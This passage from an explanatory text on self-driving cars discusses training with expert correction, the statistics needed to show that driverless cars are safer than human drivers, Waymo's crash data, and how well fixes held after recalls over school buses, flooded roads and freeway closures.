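In step 2 of DAgger, the model stays in control while the expert only says what to do. In the racing game, this is harmless because the game puts a fallen kart back on the track. On a public road, the car might drift towards oncoming traffic while the safety driver names the correct steering angle without applying it, so in practice the driver takes over.

A takeover provides some of the data DAgger requires, because it records a situation the model's own driving led to and the driver's way out of it. But the training data lack the worse situations that would have followed, so recordings are less informative when drivers intervene early, even though doing so makes the road safer.

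Simulation can supply those situations by letting the car drift across the line, generating the view from there, and repeating the scene with different speeds and starting positions. A program with access to the full state of the simulated scene can act as the expert, as one did in *Super Mario Bros.* Luo and colleagues' closed-loop training also used situations that their driving models had reached themselves.

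As with Tesla's recreated scenes, this works better for planning than for perception, because it's easier to calculate where a car will be after a steering error than to reproduce how a wet windscreen blurs a cyclist at night. A model trained on simulated images also receives different inputs on the road.

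## How low must error be in driving, and how can it be shown?

Suppose a detector processes ten camera frames a second and misses a nearby pedestrian in 1% of them. It then misses the pedestrian in one frame every ten seconds on average. The danger depends on whether the misses are scattered or come in long runs.

If misses are independent from frame to frame, a tracker can fill the gaps. The chance of missing a pedestrian in five consecutive frames, or half a second, is 0.01⁵, which is one in ten billion. With a pedestrian always in view, that would happen about once in 280,000 hours. But a detector with the same 1% error rate per frame could instead miss one pedestrian in 100 for the entire time that person is in view. A car that passes 100 pedestrians an hour would then completely miss one every hour, and the tracker would have nothing to follow.

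Misses continue as long as their cause remains, as with the trucks covered in trees. Shared causes also limit how much a second sensor reduces misses. In the earlier example, the camera and lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians. If they fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000. If 40% of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the lidar miss, both miss about one pedestrian in 250.

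The death rate among human drivers gives a rough idea of how low a car's error rate must be. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, gives a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers in 2013. That is one death in 92 million miles, or 3.7 million hours at 25 miles an hour. Suppose the car still passes 100 pedestrians an hour and one in 1,000 of those it overlooks is killed. To match the human rate, it could overlook at most one pedestrian in about 370,000, even if it caused no other deaths. The camera and lidar with shared weaknesses overlook about 1,500 times as many.

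Speech recognition can tolerate far more errors than driving. The best recogniser in Artificial Analysis' ranking gets 1.7% of words wrong, which at 150 words a minute is about one mistake every 24 seconds. Most of these mistakes briefly confuse the reader or need a quick correction. A wrong word in a medical record can do serious harm, but someone usually has time to check it.

Matching the average human driver is only one possible standard, and a fairly low one, since Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that releasing imperfect cars early could help them improve faster and save more lives overall, but that a backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

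### The rule of three

If a car has a failure rate of *F* per mile, and failures are independent, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is

$$(1-F)^n\approx e^{-nF}$$

The higher *F* is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of *F* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$e^{-nF}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad F=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

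Statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper limit on a failure rate when a test has produced no failures. After a million miles without a failure, for example, the rate could plausibly be as high as three per million miles.

A bound of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles requires 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

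A clean record of that length would show only that the car is probably no worse than human drivers. Measuring its death rate, or proving an improvement, takes much more driving:

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
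| The car's rate to within 20%, if it is about the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The bottom row comes from the formula

$$n=\lambda\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{H-\lambda}\right)^2$$

where *H* is the human rate and λ is the car's true rate. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Leaving out the second number reduces the requirement for deaths to 5 billion miles, but the test would then miss a real improvement half the time.

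The required distance depends on the size of the improvement. Kalra and Paddock put it at 215 billion miles for a 5% reduction in deaths. For an 80% reduction, about 580 million miles would be enough (calculated from exact probabilities, because their formula is unreliable when so few deaths are expected). They concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety" before release. That was true of the test fleets of 2016, but large commercial fleets can now cover such distances after release.

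Companies can learn sooner from minor events. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of low-severity collisions, a rate Waymo uses to track improvement. Minor collisions are a weaker guide to deaths, because driverless cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers, and the human ratio of minor crashes to fatal ones may not apply to them.

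### When the software changes

All these calculations treat the car as one unchanging system. In a message quoted in Derek Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out that the RAND argument assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. But a data feedback loop is meant to change the system. Each retrained version may behave differently even in scenes the previous version handled well, so miles driven before retraining are evidence about a different system.

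If the count of miles restarted with every software update, deaths would be impossible to assess. In the second quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 17 million miles a month without a human driver. If a version lasted one month and nobody died, the rule of three would put its death rate below 18 per 100 million miles, which is about 16 times the human rate. Injuries are easier to assess. At current rates, Waymo's cars have about 11 injury crashes a month, and human drivers would have about 64 over the same distance. A month is therefore enough to show that a version has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but not that it is as safe as the previous version. A version that was 50% worse would have about 17 injury crashes in a month, and an unchanged one would have at least that many about 7% of the time by chance.

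To count miles driven before an update as evidence about the new version, a company needs a separate argument that the update did not make the car much worse. If engineers can justify claiming that the new version's death rate is at most twice the old version's, they can double the old bound and apply it to the new version. They can support that claim by running both versions on the same recordings and simulated scenes, including every past failure, and by releasing the new version to a few cars first. If there is a 10% chance that the update pushed the death rate above the limit, no number of earlier miles can give 95% confidence that the new version is below it.

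These tests are weakest on rare cases that no one has recorded, which are the most likely source of deaths. A retrained network could lose its ability to recognise something that appears in none of the test scenes.

Insurers have a related problem when a customer's risk changes. They usually handle it with credibility weighting, which averages old and new experience and gives the new experience more weight as it accumulates. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this method to self-driving cars that move into new operating conditions. The method is a sensible way to set a price, but the weights depend on a judgment about how relevant the old miles are.

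Waymo pools all its versions when it reports crash rates. It defends this on its *Safety Impact* page by arguing that recent miles make up most of the total, and that studies of automatic braking also combine products from several manufacturers. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure a technology's overall effect. To judge whether a particular release is safe, Waymo relies on a review of each version before release and on a "safety case", a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

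### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published the best evidence that a driving system can be safer than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

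| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals come from the number of Waymo crashes in each row (about 183, 80 and 3), treating the human benchmark as exact. The last row is the most sensitive to a few extra crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance, so the reduction is certainly large, but two more Waymo crashes would have lowered it from 95% to 91%. Waymo counts a crash in this row only after a police report confirms the injury, and it lists cases without a report as unknown.

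The human benchmark for injury crashes includes an upward correction because an estimated 32% of them go unreported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version of this comparison and covers 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. It found significantly fewer crashes for all three outcomes. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower, with an interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

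The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion with its own method. It went through the crash reports that companies must file with the US government and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

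The results varied between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but this figure measures a different outcome over a different period. Some of the gap may also arise because Waymo weights the benchmark towards the streets its cars use, and dense areas generally have more crashes.

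### What can be said about deaths

Waymo does not report a separate death rate and says it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. The rule of three supports this. Even if no crash involving a Waymo car had been fatal, the upper bound after 271.3 million miles would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a Tucson news report, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car. If that were the only death, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be 1.7 per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, so the record can't yet rule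 out a death rate somewhat above the human one.

The national rate is also a poor benchmark for a robotaxi. It includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, and it counts deaths differently from a robotaxi's rate. When two human drivers collide and one person dies, that death counts once against the miles of both vehicles. A death in a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver counts in full against Waymo's miles alone. Waymo shows how much this matters with figures for all American crashes in 2022, when there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles.

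The large reduction in serious injuries is indirect evidence that deaths are lower too. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But that test depends on the simulator, and it can't reveal kinds of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

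### Objections to the comparison

Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that companies' safety dashboards can serve as public relations that play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo's reply answers part of this criticism, since its figures include every injury crash regardless of fault and also count crashes in which another driver hits a Waymo car that has stopped in the road. But a crash rate leaves out a stalled car that blocks a fire engine without touching it. Waymo also claims more in its publicity than its data support, as in its September 2026 announcement, which calls the evidence "unequivocal".

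Infobae also reports the objection that Waymo's cars are new and full of sensors, while the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the gap might mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. Insurance data answer the point about old cars well. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than recent models with modern driver assistance. The pattern of crashes also doesn't fit the objection, because emergency braking mainly prevents a car from running into the one ahead, whereas Waymo's largest gain is at intersections, with 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404.

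Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The published evidence therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than the current mix of drivers, which includes distracted ones, but it doesn't show how they compare with careful drivers.

Empty cars also affect the comparison. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, but Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect using federal reports on driverless cars from several companies. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers. For driverless cars with someone inside,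 the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the 38-point gap.

If we scale up Waymo's injury rate in the same proportion, its reduction falls from 82% to about 72%. This adjustment is rough because trips with passengers may be on different roads and at different times. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes are also down by 82%. That is strong evidence that most of the safety gain is real.

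Other flaws in the data make driverless cars look worse. Researchers often treat a crash as serious if a vehicle needed towing. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless company's car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, although the driverless car was usually the one standing still. Companies tow cars that can't resume driving on their own, even when the damage is slight. Counting every tow made backing crashes look ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers, but counting only tows of the other vehicle left no backing crashes in the sample.

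### What Tesla publishes

Tesla's published mileage, the 10 billion miles described earlier, is far larger than Waymo's, but it mostly measures how the software performs with a human driver supervising it. Suppose the software alone would crash once every 100,000 miles and drivers prevent 99% of those crashes. The cars would then crash once every 10 million miles, and the total would be very weak evidence of how they would do without the driver. Supervision can also fail, because watching a system that rarely makes mistakes is monotonous and drivers may come to trust it too much.

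Calculating a crash rate for driverless operation requires both the number of crashes and the number of miles driven, but US rules require companies to report crashes and not mileage. IIHS noted in July 2026 that Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage and other companies do not, so outsiders can't calculate a comparable rate for Tesla's robotaxis. Crash counts alone don't measure risk per mile. Tesla accounts for most of the federal reports on driver-assistance systems, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this to the size of its fleet.

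Companies also fill in the federal forms differently. Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang searched the reports for 2021 to 2024 for "None" and found 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. A researcher who relied on that entry to identify driverless crashes would wrongly conclude that almost all of them involved Waymo cars. IIHS president David Harkey says the present system "isn’t good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

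### From crash rates back to perception

A self-driving car can crash rarely even if it often makes perception errors. A cautious planner can leave enough room that a late detection does no harm, and most overlooked pedestrians never step into the road. Remote staff can also help a Waymo car that is unsure about its surroundings. Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93. That is an excellent result for the whole service, but it doesn't show how many pedestrians the cars failed to detect.

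Many crashes are also weak evidence about the driverless car's perception. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions. In the more severe rear-end crashes that Jang studied, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. If a car is hit while waiting at a red light, the crash may help show how abruptly it stopped, but not whether it recognised the light.

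The published rates also don't show that Waymo's data feedback loop caused the improvement over human drivers. Waymo's cars have lidar, obey speed limits and are never driven drunk, all of which would help even if the software never learned from a failure. If the loop were making the cars much safer, the gap with human drivers should widen as the miles accumulate. Jang cites an earlier peer-reviewed study that found 80% fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, and the figure is only 82% after 38 times as much driving.

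This is weak evidence against the loop. The early study had very few injury crashes (7.1 million miles would produce about five at Waymo's current rate), and Waymo has since moved into new areas, where a constant rate could hide progress. The newest miles are also inconclusive. Subtracting Waymo's figures to March 2026 from the June 2026 figures leaves about 27 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles, or 0.5 per million, down from 0.7 before. But the human benchmark also fell, from 3.9 to about 3.2, because it depends on where the cars drive. Waymo's rate for the quarter was therefore 83% below the benchmark, which is indistinguishable from the earlier 82%.

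A direct test would run two software versions on the same streets at the same time, much as Amazon tested its rewrites on some customers and not others. If the newer version had 20% fewer injury crashes, each version would have to drive about 415 million miles to show the difference, assuming Waymo's present crash rate and the same confidence and power that Kalra and Paddock used.

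## Do fixes made after failures on the road hold?

Waymo's low crash rate can't show whether a particular repair worked, because a car can repeat a dangerous mistake many times without hitting anything. Recall reports are more useful. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must describe it and its remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. For a driverless car, the remedy is usually new software for the whole fleet.

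### Waymo and school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and down its other side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

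Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the cause. The cars had a feature to keep them from obstructing "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. The car had already detected the bus and begun to stop, so the failure was in planning rather than perception.

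| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software with the fault, which reaches most cars in mid-September |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later traces to the fault |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car in Austin passes a school bus after a remote worker's mistake |
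| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. This looks like a changed rule, but Waymo doesn't say whether engineers wrote the new priority by hand or trained a network to follow it.

### Violations after the fix

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses. On 20 November 2025, its lawyers complained to Waymo about 19 violations, five of which happened after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix. But the violations continued after 17 November, and the district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

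In early December the district helped Waymo gather targeted data by providing a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars for the four-hour session, which it described as "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that two or three more violations followed. Waymo may not have trained on the data by then, so these violations don't show that the data were useless. But a session about lights mainly helps perception, and the fault Waymo had described was in planning.

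The violation of 12 January had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates crashes, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

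Here the software's first response was safe, but human support overruled it. Perception still contributed, because a system that had identified the bus and its signals with high confidence would not have needed human help. If Waymo trained on the worker's answer without checking it, the mistake would also add a wrong label to the training data.

Five other drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Hafezizadeh puts illegal passes by all drivers in the district at a little over 7,000 a year, compared with 10,000 to 12,000 before the cameras, and attributes the drop to fewer repeat offenders. Waymo's 24 violations are a tiny share of that total, but we can't tell whether its cars or human drivers are more likely to pass a stopped bus without knowing how often each meets one.

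### What NHTSA's query can and can't show

NHTSA opened the November 2026 query, RQ26006, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo's stated completion date for the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA will look for the causes of the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

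A majority of incidents after the fix doesn't mean that the fix made no difference. The fault was widespread for about two months before the fix was complete, while NHTSA's investigation continued for nearly a year afterwards. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before and 30 in the 12 months after. Most would then have come after the fix, but the monthly number would have fallen from 10 to 2.5. Waymo's cars were also driving about twice as far each week by mid-2026. (School holidays work the other way, since they leave fewer months in which a car could meet a school bus.)

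Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers because NHTSA marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing. Public counts suggest that the total includes many incidents the schools hadn't reported by early 2026. Austin had recorded 19 violations by 20 November 2025, and Atlanta's schools had recorded six, the latest on 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). By the end of January, the two districts had added only about eight. If NHTSA counted all of the earlier violations, it must have found at least 25 or so after the fix. Most of those must have happened after January or in other places, or come from Waymo's own records.

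It's also doubtful that all the early violations came from this one fault. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all from 25 September to 14 November, while the two districts had recorded 25 violations. Some violations may not have led to a citation, but Atlanta's count goes back to May, and any violation before the August release must have had another cause. The November fix could therefore have worked as intended and still left cars passing school buses for other reasons.

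Waymo's reply, if complete, is fairly strong evidence of later improvement. Austin's count rose by five in the eight weeks after 20 November. At that pace, there would have been about a dozen more violations during the roughly five months of school between March and November 2026, and the district's cameras would probably have recorded them. However, software that reached every car the previous November can't explain an improvement that began in March. The improvement must have come from later changes, better answers by remote workers, or both.

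### Floods, freeways and police officers

Waymo announced four more recalls in 2026. The table compares them with the school-bus failures.

| Failure | What failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Planning | Software with a new priority, closest to a rule |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Human support, after the car was unsure | Still under investigation |
| Flooded road, April | Planning | Restriction |
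| Freeway construction zones, April and May | Perception and planning | Restriction, then software, maps and more remote support |
| Police hand signals, May | Planning | Software |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November | Cause not yet published | Restriction |

The flooded-road failure is the clearest case of bad planning after correct perception. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove in. More labelled pictures of floods would not have fixed this, because the car had already recognised the hazard. The defect was present in software going back to March 2022, so it had probably gone unnoticed for four years while few cars met a flood on a fast road.

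Waymo restricted its fleet the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. When it filed the recall in May, it was still developing a permanent remedy. The restriction relies partly on forecasts instead of the car's sensors, and it works only if Waymo knows which roads might flood.

The freeway failures also involved perception. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In some cases the software may have recognised the zone but prioritised avoiding another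 hazard.

The seven cars that made this mistake in one day also show how a fleet differs from a group of human drivers. Cars with the same software have the same weaknesses, so several can fail at around the same time. This gives engineers several examples at once, but it violates the assumption in simple safety calculations, such as the rule of three, that failures are independent.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began releasing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, which probably required new training, and changed the order of priorities. It also makes the car slow down when it may be in such a zone, which is sensible when detection is uncertain. Waymo began resuming freeway trips on 25 June.

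Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Three cars drove into an active construction zone, and the next day another car briefly used the shoulder, trying to overtake police who were slowing the traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and, on 19 November, filed a recall for which it had no permanent fix, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times).

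The 11 incidents came in 40 days, and the June filing had listed 13 in 38 days, so the earlier remedy didn't end the problem. It may have reduced the number of incidents per mile, but Waymo hasn't published how many freeway miles its cars drove in either period. Driving around a police roadblock also looks like a new kind of failure, while the June software was meant to prevent cars from entering construction zones.

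The other recall of 19 November followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled the Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). The car had recognised the signal, but its software dropped the instruction once the officer was out of view. Testing a detector on single images of officers can't reveal this fault. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, six months after the crash, and no evidence is available yet on whether the fix will last.

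Another investigation shows how hard it can be to say what failed. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time. A feedback loop could label this event a success for detection and braking, or a failure to slow down earlier with children nearby, and each label would train the next version differently.

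### What a restriction costs

Restricting where cars drive is the most dependable of these fixes while the restriction is in place. A car that never enters a freeway can't drive into a freeway construction zone, and engineers don't need a large test to confirm that. The restriction also takes effect at once, whereas the freeway software began reaching cars four weeks after the May incidents.

But a restriction doesn't improve the driving system, and it cuts off data that might. Once the fleet avoids roads that may flood, it stops recording how floods look and how its cars respond to them. Waymo then has to get examples from simulation, test tracks or human drivers. Deciding when to lift a restriction is also difficult. Waymo lifted its freeway restriction in June after validating its software, and the failures returned by October.

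Cost also affects which failures get a restriction, since staying off a few flooded roads costs a taxi service much less than missing both rush hours. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, more than eight hours a day. NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked Waymo about the request in an email of 24 November 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused.

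### The fire truck and the school bus

Chang and colleagues argue that companies tend to patch the exact failure they have seen but not closely similar ones. Their main example is a driving system involved in a fatal crash with a parked fire truck in 2023. They found no reports of later fire-truck crashes and infer that the maker probably patched that scenario. In 2025, the same system failed with a parked school bus. They treat the bus as functionally identical to the fire truck, since both are public service vehicles stopped in traffic with people likely to be nearby.

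This is weak evidence that a patch failed to generalize. The absence of reports doesn't show that there was a patch, because if such crashes happened once every two years on average, there would be a 37% chance of two years without one even if nobody had changed anything. The school-bus failure came from a staged test, so it doesn't show how often the system fails in ordinary driving. And without results from before the supposed patch, we can't tell whether the system's handling of school buses had improved, worsened or stayed the same.

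The two situations also require different responses from a driver. A car can safely treat a fire truck parked in its lane as a large box and either stop or go around it. When a school bus has its stop arm out, the car must wait and not go around it, even if the car's own lane is empty. A system could therefore handle parked fire trucks very well and still fail badly at school buses.

Waymo's recall is better evidence because the cause and the date of the fix are on record. It partly supports Chang and colleagues, since the cars could still fail at the same task in other ways after engineers repaired one fault. Engineers might have found more of these faults if they had tested every way of passing a stopped school bus.

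But it also shows that repairing faults by group can spread a mistake as well as a correction. Chang and colleagues propose yielding to public service vehicles as one such group. Waymo's software already had a similarly broad rule, to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, and it led cars to pass school buses. Getting out of the way is right when a fire engine approaches from behind, but wrong when a bus is letting children off.

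### When an update breaks something that worked

The school-bus fault was itself the result of an update. The feature for priority vehicles had been in the cars before, and according to Waymo it caused this behaviour only after the August release changed the predictions it relied on. Researchers call a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong a negative flip. A positive flip is the reverse, and together they determine how the error rate changes:

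$$\text{new error}=\text{old error}-\text{positive flips}+\text{negative flips}$$

Suppose the old version fails in 1,000 of 10,000 test scenes and the new one fails in 800. The error rate falls from 10% to 8% whether the update fixed 200 scenes and broke none, or fixed 500 and broke 300. The difference hardly matters for a photo app, but a car that now fails in 300 scenes it used to handle might fail at something that passengers, police and other drivers had come to rely on.

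When error rises, the formula implies that the negative flip rate is at least as large as the increase. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with simulated pedestrians, the first round of training cut the LAW model's success rate by 18.1 percentage points, so at least 18.1% of the scenes flipped from right to wrong.

Developers can discourage negative flips during training. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan et al., 2021) trains a new image classifier to stay close to the old one, with extra weight on the examples that the old one got right. This leaves the new model freer to change its answers where the old one was wrong. Using a group of networks as the reference reduced flips further. A driving system needs more than this, because a flip can also arise from how components interact. Waymo's new prediction method could have been more accurate on average and still have triggered the wrong response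 in an unchanged planning feature.

The usual safeguard is a regression test, a stored collection of cases that engineers rerun on every new version. If the new version fails a case that the old one passed, they investigate before releasing it. Turning wrong predictions into tests, as Tesla does, is one way to build such a collection.

A rough calculation shows how a regression test could have missed the school-bus fault. Waymo said in January 2026 that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If they met 2,000 a week in the autumn of 2025, the 12 citations over seven weeks work out to about one per 1,200 encounters. At that rate, a test with 300 ordinary school-bus scenes would have had a 78% chance of showing no failure, and a 95% chance of catching the fault would have required about 3,600 scenes. The real failure rate was higher, because not every violation led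 to a citation, but a test with a few hundred scenes could still easily have missed the fault.

Chang and colleagues point out that frequent retraining creates more opportunities for regressions, so a faster feedback loop needs more of this testing. The scenes also have to run long enough for the fault to appear. It appeared after a car had slowed or stopped for the bus, so the car would have passed a test that ended when it stopped.
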